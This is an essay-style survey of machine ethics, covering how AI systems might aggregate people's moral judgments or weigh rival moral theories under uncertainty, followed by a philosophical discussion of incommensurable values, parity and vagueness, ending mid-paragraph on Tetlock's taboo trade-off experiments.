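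Removing such traits would not meet her main objection, which is that an algorithm is a policy, while each question on the website is about a single crash. Someone might want a car to swerve away from a child and hit an old man instead. As a rule for all cars, this would make supermarket car parks too dangerous for old people to go shopping. Sparing only pedestrians who cross legally would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking. Thinking about policies also brings up options that the website leaves out, such as better crossings and guardrails. Jaques's argument fits Chen and Xie's finding that people were less willing to sacrifice a miner when they judged the engineers who program a robot than when they judged the robot alone.

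This objection applies less to the kidney study, because kidneys will remain scarce regardless of changes to the roads, and the algorithm has to break ties somehow. But its participants also judged one kidney and two patients at a time. They didn't see that the harm from their preferences would fall almost entirely on patients with hard-to-match blood types, an effect that only the simulations revealed. A better survey would show people these effects and ask again.

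Kim and colleagues make a more general objection. The fact that people favour the rich does not show that a machine ought to. Anyone who adds the premise that machines ought to share our values must justify it, and more data about our values cannot do that. Kim and colleagues would have the machine take its moral principles from ethical theory and use data only to establish facts. For example, a care robot might start from the principle that it must respect an informed refusal, and use what it has learned about patients to judge whether a particular patient understands the risk.

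Both objections have replies. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) suggests that combining many people's judgments may produce a system that is morally better than any of those people, because individual mistakes cancel out. A learning program may also overrule training judgments that do not fit the general pattern. These are good replies to the worry about eccentric mistakes, but prejudice against homeless people is a shared bias, so the program would probably learn it as the pattern and overrule the people who lack it.

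A defender can answer the is-ought objection by adding the moral premise that people should have a say in rules that may kill them. This premise is quite plausible, and it gives survey results some authority even when they are mistaken, much as election results have. It also limits that authority, since few people think a fair vote may decide whose life counts for less. Noothigattu and colleagues allow for such limits. They hope to add ethical and legal principles to their system over time, and to use the learned weights only when the principles do not settle a case.

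The designer of the care robot could do the same. If she rules out pressing a competent patient and keeps the other ratings as they are, the choice is between accepting his refusal and asking again in an hour. The robot accepts if the weight on the patient's ratings is above 0.524 and otherwise asks again, so a mistake about the weights would subject him to at most one more question.

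## Moral theories as the sources of the ratings

The designer of the care robot may not know whether a patient's freedom matters more than his health, and polling more people would only tell her what they think. She could instead use moral theories as her sources and weight each by her credence in it, the probability she gives to its being correct. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows these facts but is unsure what she ought to do, because she doesn't know how strong her duties to distant strangers are.

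### Expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues call a theory's rating of an option its choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Their default rule is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

EC(a) = C(T₁) × CW₁(a) + C(T₂) × CW₂(a) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(a)

Here C(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory i and CWᵢ(a) is that theory's rating of option a. The credences add up to 1.

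Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.8 in a lenient theory that rates the meal 5 and the nets 3, and 0.2 in a demanding theory that rates the meal 0 and the nets 40. The meal scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4, and the nets score 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 40 = 10.4. Under the rule, she should buy the nets, even though the lenient theory rates the meal higher and she thinks that theory is four times as likely to be right.

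Some philosophers think that someone unsure which moral theory is true should follow the one she finds most probable. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* shows why a similar rule can be a mistake when the uncertainty is about facts. Jill, a doctor, can treat a skin complaint with drug A, which will partly cure it, or with B or C. One of those two is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but she can't tell which. If a perfect cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of 0, and A has 90. Jill should prescribe A, even though it is certain not to be the best drug. By the same reasoning, an option that no moral theory ranks highest can be the right choice for someone unsure which theory is true. But according to the encyclopedia, it is unclear how, if at all, expected utility theory extends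 to moral uncertainty.

Other philosophers hold that Alice's moral beliefs make no difference to what she ought to do. If the demanding theory is true, she ought to buy the nets. This may be correct as an account of right and wrong, but it doesn't help the robot's designer, who cannot program the robot to follow whichever theory is true.

### Theories without a shared unit

Alice's sum assumes that 40 on the demanding theory and 5 on the lenient one are in the same unit. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, lists comparing values across theories as one of the three most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like ordinary uncertainty. A utilitarian can measure a lie by the happiness it produces or destroys, but someone who believes in a duty not to lie has no rate at which to convert that duty into happiness.

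Comparing ratings from different moral theories is like comparing Ann's headache with Ben's, but the designer has even less evidence, because a theory has no face or brain to observe and she can't imagine being in its place.

Some theories rank options without specifying how much better one is than another. A duty-based theory, for example, may only rank telling the truth above staying silent and staying silent above lying. A theory with incomparable values may not rank every pair of options. MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend different rules depending on which comparisons are possible within each theory and between theories.

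Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, mention a more hopeful approach of asking people what they should do under moral uncertainty and inferring a common scale from their answers. Suppose a kind lie would spare a patient some grief, and an ethicist thinks a robot should tell it unless the credence in a duty-based theory is above 0.2, with the rest in a utilitarian theory. At 0.2 the expected harm and benefit are equal, so the lie must be 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as bad on the duty-based theory as it is good on the utilitarian one. This works like the standard gamble, with credences in place of the chances of an outcome. But the ethicist can answer only if she already has some sense of how the two theories compare, which sceptics deny.

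### Fanaticism

Even with a common unit, a theory that almost nobody believes can determine the whole result if its ratings are large enough, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with FROBO, a small firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms in a burning residential building. In the room on the right, someone has collapsed and will die unless FROBO controls the flames. Four people live behind a closed door on the left, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they are still inside.

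The paper's version of utilitarianism favours the left room, where FROBO would save two people on average. The duty-based theory favours the right room, because it includes an absolute duty to save a person in immediate danger.

| Theory | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Duty-based theory | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

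FROBO goes right, even though going left is better according to a theory with 99 per cent of the credence. It would go left only if the credence in the duty-based theory fell below about one in 9,000.

Szabo and colleagues call a rule k-fanatical if, for any starting set of theories and options, it is possible to add theories with a total credence of at most k that determine the ranking and override the original theories. They call a rule Pascalian if this is possible however small k is, after Pascal's Wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. They prove that expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian. In outline, the proof divides the new theory's ratings by its credence, so that the low credence cancels out, and then makes the gaps between them larger than any difference in the old totals.

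They examine three alternatives:

- **Maximin** looks only at each option's lowest rating and ignores credences, so a new theory with very low ratings for everything takes over. It too is Pascalian, and it sends FROBO right.
- **The trimmed mean** removes the most extreme ratings of each option, up to a credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. It resists any theories whose total credence is k or less but is fanatical above that. With k at 0.1, FROBO goes left.
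- **The median** uses the rating in the middle once the credences are counted, so that at most half the credence lies on either side. It isn't fanatical for any credence below one half, and FROBO goes left.

Each remedy for fanaticism has a drawback. With the trimmed mean, FROBO's duty-based theory has no influence at a credence of 0.10 but decides the matter at 0.11. With the median, any theory with more than half the credence always wins. Suppose the designer has a credence of 0.51 that a comforting lie is slightly better than the truth and 0.49 that it is a terrible wrong. The robot would lie, even if the wrong were a thousand times worse. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest that a moderate amount of trimming is probably the best compromise. Both rules also require the theories' ratings to be on one scale already, so neither helps with theories that have no shared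 unit.

Whether FROBO's choice is a mistake depends on what the ratings and credences represent. Jill would be right to refuse a drug with a 1 per cent chance of killing her patient. FROBO's case is similar if the duty-based theory's ratings are in the utilitarian unit, because going left then has a 1 per cent chance of being a wrong thousands of times more serious than the one it would avoid. But Szabo and colleagues describe those ratings only as a numerical stand-in for the force of an obligation. They also read the credences as the shares of a society that support each theory. On that reading the complaint against FROBO's choice is much stronger, because 1 per cent of people have overruled everyone else by stating their view in larger numbers.

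Normalizing the ratings would send FROBO left. With only two options, every theory that isn't indifferent gets the same gap between them, so FROBO would follow the theory with more credence. Szabo and colleagues reply that one cannot simply normalize away differences in the size of the gap, since some moral views treat certain acts, such as torture, as enormously worse than others. If a theory rates torture at minus infinity, its ratings can't be normalized this way, because they have no finite standard deviation to divide by.

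### MacAskill's procedure

William MacAskill's approach covers theories that share a unit, theories that don't, and theories that only rank. Kyle Bogosian adapted it for machines in 2017, and Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, set out his version in four steps:

1. Merge all the theories that share a unit into one, by averaging their ratings in proportion to their credences. The merged theory gets their combined credence.
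2. Score each ranking-only theory with a form of Borda count, in which an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it.
3. Divide each set of ratings by its standard deviation (variance normalization).
4. Multiply by the credences, add up, and choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose a man in a care home asks a robot whether his sister is alive, on a day when his son is due to visit. The robot can tell him now, wait until the son arrives, or lie. The designer has a credence of 0.3 in ordinary utilitarianism, which rates these options 0, 10 and 20, and 0.2 in a version that gives extra weight to the worse off, which rates them 10, 15 and 5. If the two theories share a unit, they can be merged into one with a credence of 0.5 and ratings of 4, 12 and 14, which are averages weighted by credence. A duty-based theory with a credence of 0.3 only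 ranks the options, with telling first and lying last, so its Borda scores are 2, 0 and −2. An ethics of care, with a credence of 0.2 and its own scale, rates them 30, 90 and 0.

| Theory | Credence | Standard deviation | Tell him now | Wait for the son | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged utilitarian | 0.5 | 4.32 | 0.93 | 2.78 | 3.24 |
| Duty-based | 0.3 | 1.63 | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Ethics of care | 0.2 | 37.4 | 0.80 | 2.41 | 0 |
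| Total | | | 0.99 | 1.87 | 1.25 |

The robot waits, although theories with 60 per cent of the credence put some other option first.

Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda rule seems to assign distances between options to theories that only rank them. Here it treats the step from telling to waiting as equal to the step from waiting to lying, though nothing in the duty-based theory supports that. If the designer listed ten slightly different delays between waiting and lying, the second step would become eleven times the first. A defender can reply that the scores only distribute influence and don't measure wrongness. That reply is reasonable, but it seems unfair for influence to depend on how finely someone has divided the options.

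Bogosian, like MacAskill, wants the standard deviation calculated over a broad, representative set of actions, but nobody has an agreed list of such actions. The two sister theories show why the set needs to be broad. Suppose the man can only tell the truth or lie, and the two theories, which share a unit, have credences of 0.3 each. One rates the truth 10 and the lie 0, while the other rates them 0 and 9.8. Merged, they give 5 and 4.9, almost a tie. If the designer normalizes over these two options alone, the merged theory's slight preference for the truth counts as a strong one. With a credence of 0.6, it outweighs a theory with a credence of 0.4 that strongly favours the lie. Over a broad set of actions, the gap of 0.1 would stay small.

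The designer may also doubt the procedure. This uncertainty about how to act under moral uncertainty is another of Sepielli's three worries. The designer could assign credences to rival procedures, but would then need another rule for combining those. In practice she has to stop somewhere, as engineers do with other modelling choices, but she will have chosen her final rule without weighing it against its rivals.

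### Learning agents that vote

Ecoffet and Lehman, working at Uber AI Labs, built these ideas into reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Philosophers usually discuss a single choice, but a learning agent makes many small choices, each of which affects the ones it faces later. When theories shared a unit, the researchers could use the credence-weighted sum of the ratings as the reward. When theories did not share one, the researchers wanted "proportional say", meaning that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its numbers, and they compared two methods of achieving this.

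In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory. Every program starts with the same budget and spends it on votes for or against actions. The agent multiplies each program's votes by its credence in that program's theory and takes the action with the highest total. The programs compete until, ideally, none could do better by voting differently, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

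In variance voting, nobody votes tactically. The agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the total of theory i's future ratings if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on with the compromise policy. It chooses the action with the highest value of

∑ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

where μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions and σᵢ² is the variance across actions, averaged over all the situations the agent meets. That average is a workable substitute for MacAskill's representative set. The estimates have to assume the compromise policy because a standard learning method would predict that each theory will get its way from then on, which is too optimistic.

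The researchers tested both methods on trolley problems in small grid worlds. In the classic case, the agent can switch a runaway trolley away from X people and onto a track where it hits one person. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, whatever the value of X, because a program gained nothing by saving part of its voting budget. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row, with the number of people threatened by the second unknown in advance, the programs saved some votes and X began to matter. Under variance voting, X mattered in both versions.

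Another test added a compromise:

| Theory | Push a large man in front of the trolley | Switch it towards two people | Do nothing, and it hits X people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Duty-based | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Under Nash voting, the agent pushed or did nothing and, apart from small artefacts of training, never switched. Under variance voting, it switched when the credences were fairly close. If X is 10, the credences are equal and this is the agent's only decision, the variance voting formula gives −0.27 for pushing, 0.49 for switching and −0.21 for doing nothing.

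Variance voting did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a "doomsday" button that neither theory favours. The utilitarian ratings were −1 for switching towards one person, −X for doing nothing and −300 for doomsday, and the duty-based ratings were −1, 0 and −10. Adding the button often changed the agent's choice from switching to doing nothing under variance voting, but Nash voting was immune to this effect. Suppose X is 5, the credence in utilitarianism is 0.55 and the agent decides only once. Under variance voting, the agent switches if there is no button. Adding the button raises the standard deviation of the utilitarian ratings to about 140, so the four extra casualties count for 4/140, or about 0.03. The duty-based objection to switching counts for 1/4.5, or about 0.22, and the agent does nothing.

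The designer could delete the button from the list because both theories rank it last, but the researchers say it isn't obvious how to extend this to more complicated cases. They don't recommend either rule over the other, and they suspect that impossibility results like Arrow's force a choice among imperfect rules. Their experiments used tiny worlds with ratings and credences fixed by hand. These experiments show clearly how the two rules fail, but not whether a machine could obtain such ratings in a real care home.

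### Three language models and their average

Takeshita and colleagues tried to get the ratings from language models. They trained three copies of DeBERTa-v3, a model released in 2021, on different parts of ETHICS, a collection of moral examples. The utilitarian copy scores a description of an action directly. The duty-based copy estimates the probability that the action is permissible for a human being. The virtue copy picks the most fitting of 695 character traits, and the action's score is how positive or negative that trait is.

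The system then follows the four steps, with equal credences for the three theories. The researchers justify the equal credences with a survey of philosophers in which consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics had 32, 31 and 37 per cent support. They normalized over the actions being compared because a representative set of actions was too hard to choose. With only two actions, this normalization reduces the procedure to a majority vote among the three copies, unless one of them rates both actions equally.

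They tested the system on short descriptions from another part of ETHICS, which records everyday moral judgments. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Agreement with everyday judgments |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 76.5% |
| Duty-based | 71.5% |
| Virtue | 77.1% |
| All three merged | 82.3% |

The improvement is weak evidence for merging moral theories in particular, because averaging several imperfect classifiers often improves accuracy whatever they represent. Agreement with common opinion is also an odd measure of success, since Takeshita and colleagues turned to ethical theory partly because common opinion may be wrong.

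The researchers also asked three doctoral students in philosophy to judge the system's answers on 20 pairs of actions, four of which lacked enough context. The students agreed with 14 of the remaining 16 answers, compared with 13 for Delphi, a model trained on a very large set of everyday judgments. This difference is too small to favor either system. All three students said that neither system would help an expert, and two said that neither would help a beginner, because neither gave reasons. Non-specialists wrote the system's training data, and the utilitarian examples asked only about the well-being of the person in the sentence, whereas a utilitarian would count everyone affected. The researchers didn't test the system on moral dilemmas, where theories disagree most.

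### Credences that depend on the context

All these systems keep the credences fixed while the agent chooses. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that credences should vary with the situation, because some theories need better information than others. In their example, FROBO is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. One room contains scarce insulin, and another contains an unconscious patient. Saving the insulin would save more lives if the blockade lasts, but a small robot in a hurry may be bad at predicting whether it will. The duty to save the patient doesn't depend on that prediction. In unforeseen situations, they would lower the credence in rule-based theories, because rules can fail there. For example, a rule against vehicles in a park shouldn't stop an ambulance.

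For each action, they give each theory a factor between 0 and 1 for how well it suits the context. One of their two methods multiplies the credence by the factor and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose utilitarianism starts at 0.6 and the duty-based theory at 0.4. For the left room, utilitarianism gets a factor of 0.1 because FROBO has limited computing power, and the duty-based theory gets a factor of 1. The products are 0.06 and 0.4, so the credences for that room become about 0.13 and 0.87. The other method takes the smaller of the credence and the factor, which gives 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. The credences for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

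The utilitarian ratings are 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, and the duty-based ratings are 0 and 3. The more cautious second method gives totals of 0.2 for the left room and 1.2 for the right, so FROBO saves the patient. It would have done so without any adjustment, because the original credences give totals of 0.6 and 1.2.

The adjustment does change the outcome in another example, but the result is strange. Szabo and Modgil replace the duty-based theory with a mixed one that follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't. The mixed theory has a rule about saving the patient but none about the insulin, so limited computation makes only its rating of the left room unreliable.

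| Theory | Credence for left | Left rating | Credence for right | Right rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rate the left room higher, yet FROBO goes right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires a rule to rank one option above another when every source does. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen under either of their methods whenever one theory rates the worse option higher than another theory rates the better one, because some context will put nearly all the credence on those two ratings.

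They argue that this isn't a defect, because it resembles Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had a lower admission rate than men overall, even though they had the higher rate in most of the largest departments. This happened because more of them applied to departments that admitted few people. The comparison explains the arithmetic well, but it doesn't justify the choice. The Berkeley figures describe different people applying to different departments, and both sets of rates are true. FROBO has one decision to make, and the left room is better whichever of its two theories is correct. If a credence is the probability that a theory is true, it also can't depend on which door the robot is considering.

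The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. Adding 10 to both utilitarian ratings doesn't change what utilitarianism recommends, but the totals become 8.2 for the left room and about 3.9 for the right, so FROBO goes left. If the credences were the same for both options, the extra points would raise both totals equally and wouldn't affect the choice.

Szabo and Modgil present their two methods as simple first attempts and don't claim that machines ought to use them. They are right that people's answers to simplified imaginary cases don't show how far to trust a theory when its forecasts are poor. But the designer can allow for poor forecasts by adjusting the ratings instead of the credences. If FROBO doubts that the blockade will last, it should lower both theories' ratings of saving the insulin. If those ratings fall far enough, both theories will favour the patient. Otherwise,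 FROBO should save the insulin.

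## Whether different values can be compared at all

Merging ratings from several moral theories or several people produces one total for each option. This makes sense only if a single number can represent everything that counts for or against an option. Many philosophers deny that it can, even when one person is choosing for herself and knows all the relevant facts.

### One value or many

Value monists hold that there is only one ultimate value, while value pluralists hold that there are several, which do not reduce to one another or to a "supervalue". Bentham, for example, was a monist who held that the one ultimate value is pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, monist utilitarians must treat friendship and knowledge as good only insofar as they contribute to happiness. A pluralist can think that friendship is worth having for its own sake.

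Even if pluralists are right, different values may have a common measure. Someone could believe that knowledge and pleasure are both good in themselves, and also that understanding a theorem is exactly as good as two hours in a warm bath. She would be a pluralist with a fixed rate for comparing the two. The rate may be implausible, but pluralism doesn't rule it out, so anyone who denies that there are such rates needs a further argument.

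Monism doesn't guarantee a common measure either. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports Ruth Chang's point that two pleasures might then be impossible to compare even if pleasure were the only value. The sharp pleasure of hearing good news, for example, is very different from the slow pleasure of an afternoon on the beach.

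The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin used "incommensurable" for values that people cannot fully achieve together. For example, a judge may have to punish a criminal to be just but forgive him to be merciful. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) distinguishes this kind of conflict from the lack of a common measure. The judge has to give up some justice or some mercy, but she may know exactly which matters more in this case.

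### A scale, a ranking or a replacement

Two values are strongly commensurable if one cardinal scale measures both, so that one can say how much better one option is than another. They are weakly commensurable if all options involving them can be ranked together, even if there is no measure of how much better one option is than the next. A weighted sum needs strong commensurability because it trades amounts of one value against amounts of another.

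Some complete rankings don't fit a weighted sum. The philosopher James Griffin called it "trumping" when any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of another. Suppose a patient's dignity trumps his comfort, and a designer gives each unit of dignity a weight of 1,000 and each hour of comfort a weight of 1. Then 1,001 hours of comfort outweigh one unit of dignity. A larger weight for dignity only raises the number of hours needed to outweigh it. The designer can reproduce the ranking only if comfort has an upper limit and dignity has a smallest step.

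People also call goods incommensurable when one cannot replace the other without loss. In Chang's example, you are offered a thrilling job in a city far from your friends. You may be certain that taking it is better and still lose something the job can't replace. The singer could be sure that she should have the operation and still regret losing her voice for the rest of her life. Her regret wouldn't show that she couldn't compare the two options. People can feel a mild version of it after choosing two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate, even if they clearly prefer the vanilla.

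### A lawyer, a clarinettist and £500

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose a law firm offers this person, Dora, £60,000 a year and an orchestra offers her £40,000. She has thought about it for months and knows what each life would be like, but neither career seems better for her than the other.

The two careers do not seem to be equally good. If the law firm raised its offer by £500, the new law job would clearly be better than the old one. If the old one were exactly as good as the orchestra, the new one would then have to be better than the orchestra. Yet the extra £500 does not settle Dora's choice.

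Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. If L is the original law job, L+ is the improved one and C is the clarinet career, it runs as follows:

1. L is not better than C, and C is not better than L.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than C.
4. Therefore L and C are not equally good, since otherwise L+ would be better than C.

No set of single numbers for the three careers can fit the first three statements. If neither L nor C has the higher number, their numbers are equal, so any number above L's is also above C's. This holds even if only the order of the numbers matters. According to *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, items related in this way don't have even a purely ordinal measure. If the argument is sound, Dora's careers are not even weakly commensurable.

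Any comparison has to be made in some respect, which Chang calls the covering consideration. The law job is obviously better in pay, but the argument is about which career is better for Dora overall. If a designer asks people to rate options without naming a respect, their answers may look impossible to compare only because they had different respects in mind.

Many philosophers share Dora's reaction, but they disagree about what explains it.

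### Ignorance

Perhaps one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and Dora just can't tell. "Better" would then be like "longer". Two sticks in a locked room are equal in length or one is longer, whether or not anybody can measure them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers claim it is a fact of logic about every comparative that, of any two things, one is at least as long, as heavy or as good as the other. There must also be a good deal that Dora doesn't know, such as whether she will still like her colleagues in ten years.

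The usual reply is that more information doesn't seem to help. In *Value Incommensurability*, a collection they edited, Andersson and Herlitz remark that asking friends or experts will not determine whether music is a higher art than sculpture. In her chapter, Chang asks whether it is plausible that, for any two very different careers, there is a precise truth about whether one more dollar of salary makes one better than the other. For Dora, there would have to be an exact pay rise, perhaps £1,312, at which the law job stopped being worse than the orchestra.

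A defender can accept this. Some philosophers think "bald" has a sharp boundary at some number of hairs that nobody could discover, and an undiscoverable sum in pounds is no stranger. The view is consistent, but its supporters must believe in a fact about Dora's life that nobody, including her, could find out.

### Incomparability and parity

Raz drew the opposite conclusion. He held that if a small improvement to one career does not settle which is better, the two are incomparable. Neither is better, they are not equal, and nothing more can be said about how they compare. This view accepts Dora's judgment as it stands, without assuming hidden facts. It also explains why she feels free to choose, since her reasons support both careers without ranking either above the other.

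Critics object that the two careers do not seem beyond comparison. Suppose Dora could instead become a dreadful clarinettist who plays outside a station, earns almost nothing and hates it. The law career is plainly better than that. Chang built her "chaining argument" on cases of this kind. Applied to Dora, it has four steps:

1. Make a list of clarinet careers that starts with the orchestra and ends at the station, in which each is slightly worse than the one before in a single respect.
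2. The last career is comparable with the law job, because it is worse.
3. A small difference in one respect cannot turn two very different but comparable things into incomparable ones.
4. Working back up the list, every career on it, including the orchestra, is therefore comparable with the law job.

By the small-improvement argument, the orchestra is neither better nor worse than the law job, nor equally good. If the two are still comparable, a fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang (2002) calls being "on a par" in *The possibility of parity*. Her best-known example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their gifts are too different to be equal, but it would be odd to call them incomparable.

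Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chaining argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". The third step resembles the principle that a heap is still a heap after losing one grain of sand, which, applied repeatedly, implies that a single grain is a heap. Chang denies that "comparable with" is vague. But if comparability has a sharp limit, then one small step somewhere on the list crosses it, and the third step of her argument is false. Raz can also agree that the law job is better than playing outside a station and deny that this shows anything about the orchestra.

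Parity also has support beyond the chain argument. Derek Parfit came to a similar view by imagining a novelist and two poets competing for a prize. The second poet is slightly better than the first but not clearly better than the novelist. Parfit called such candidates imprecisely equal, and thought this imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis makes parity easier to understand. One thing is better than another if rationality requires a preference for it, and two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. Dora could reasonably prefer the law, and a friend with the same information could reasonably prefer the orchestra. If cases in which someone has no preference are also counted, the analysis allows 15 possible relations between two things, whereas Chang proposes four.

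### Vagueness

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome thinks that "better" is vague in the same way as "redder", so no new relation is needed. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. The colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and those near the purple end definitely are not. For the colours in between, there is no definite answer.

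Suppose only pay and music matter to Dora, and any figure from £15,000 to £25,000 is a reasonable value to put on a year of making music. Each figure is what Broome calls a sharpening, one way to make "better career" precise. On the theory of vagueness he uses, a statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. The original law job pays £20,000 more than the orchestra, so it is better if the music is worth less than £20,000 and worse if it is worth more. The £500 rise moves the boundary to £20,500, so the law job is better on slightly more sharpenings, but still not on all of them.

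This produces the reaction that seemed puzzling. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the argument does not distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Premises 1 and 3 may seem true because it is not definitely true that either career is better, which is a weaker claim than that neither is better.

Broome once had a more ambitious argument, based on a "collapsing principle". Roughly, if X is definitely not better than Y, and Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. If this were true, vagueness could not coexist with the other two relations. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers to take holidays in large countries but doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, China definitely is, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but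 France might be better than Ireland. By the principle, France is definitely better, so it must be definitely large. But comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction. Broome thinks the example is contrived and that the principle may well hold in common cases, but he no longer relies on it.

Broome's main argument now concerns sequences of choices, which he illustrates with a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. In Dora's version, she first turns down the £60,000 law job for the orchestra. The next day, she leaves the orchestra for an otherwise identical law job that pays £59,500, so she ends up with £500 less than she could have had. If the careers are incomparable or on a par, it is hard to say what she did wrong, because she never chose the worse of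 the two options in front of her. On Broome's view, every sharpening makes one of her choices a mistake, because either the first law job was better than the orchestra or the orchestra was better than the second law job. She therefore definitely made a mistake, though it may be indefinite which choice it was.

Chang replies that people may change direction even when they lose something by it, and that the freedom to do so is part of the purpose of hard choices. This is more convincing if Dora switches after ten years than if she switches overnight. But Broome would say that someone who changes her mind after ten years may also have made a mistake, which seems too harsh.

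Chang also has a more direct argument against vagueness. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can settle the question by stipulating where baldness begins. But if Dora stipulates that "better career" means the law, she still hasn't settled which career is better. Chang thinks this holds even when little is at stake. A teacher who cannot decide which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful doesn't find out by declaring that Timmy's is. Chang is right that stipulation does not help here, but the contrast with baldness is less clear than it looks. If a legal right depended on being bald, an arbitrary definition might also seem to leave the important question open.

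For Dora's choice, vagueness seems the best of the four readings. Nearly everyone accepts that "better" is vague, and vagueness explains why each rise brings the law job closer to being better and why a rise of more than £5,000 would make it clearly better. The reading is less convincing for Mozart and Michelangelo, where the sharpenings are much harder to specify.

### Friendship and money

Raz also argued that some goods depend on people's refusal to compare them. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz thinks they would be right. On his view, believing that companionship and money are incommensurable is part of being able to have certain relationships. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than any sum. That would mean everyone who chose money over companionship was acting against reason, which he denies.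 He thinks such a person has chosen a life that may be fulfilling in other ways but lacks this sort of companionship.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that to be good is to be something it is rational to value, and that people rationally value different things in different ways. We might admire a painting, love a child and use a car. In her view, a judgment that one good is better overall than another is neither true nor false if comparing them would serve no practical purpose. She gives three reasons why a comparison might serve none. Some comparisons are pointless, such as ranking every work of art ever made. Others would spoil something, such as a free Sunday afternoon when you want to follow your mood. Others involve goods that have very different roles in our thinking. If the only way to save your dying mother were to give up a friendship, you would ask what you owed each of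 them, without calculating the total value of a mother and a friend.

Chang replies to all three. First, people sometimes have to make comparisons that would usually be pointless, as when a museum can save only one of two paintings from a fire. Second, few choices resemble a free Sunday. Third, two goods can be comparable even if there is no property that both have in some amount, so their different roles do not show that they are incomparable.

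Chang replies that Raz's example suggests friendship and money can be compared. Many people would refuse to give up a friend for money but would gladly give up money to keep a friend. This asymmetry would be hard to explain if the two were incomparable, because then neither could rank above the other. Chang calls such cases "emphatic comparability" because friendship is so much more valuable than ordinary sums of money that it seems insulting to ask. She also objects that, on Raz's account, whether two goods are incommensurable depends on which social conventions someone has joined.

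Neither side's view fully fits ordinary behaviour. Plenty of married people accept jobs that take them away for a month, partly for the pay, and their spouses are not insulted. This suggests that the offer in Raz's example offends because someone is buying the absence itself. Raz and Anderson may therefore be right that anyone who puts a price on a friendship misunderstands friendship, and Chang may also be right that the friendship and the money are still comparable.

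Their argument raises a problem for anyone collecting ratings. If a care home asks a son how many pounds each visit to his father is worth, he may refuse to answer. The designer cannot record the value as zero, because the son values the visits, or as infinite, because he sometimes misses one to go to work. She can instead ask which visits he would keep if he had to work more hours. He could answer that without treating the visits as something for sale.

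### Taboo trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses "taboo trade-off" for an exchange of something people hold sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants expressed more moral outrage at buying and selling human organs, votes or the right to adopt orphans than at paying someone to clean a house.

In another of these experiments, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to pay for a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy. In the "taboo" version, the alternative was to keep $1 million for the hospital's other needs. In the "tragic" version, it was to save another sick child. The researchers also varied which option he chose, and whether he decided quickly and easily or after long and difficult thought. This produced eight versions of the story.

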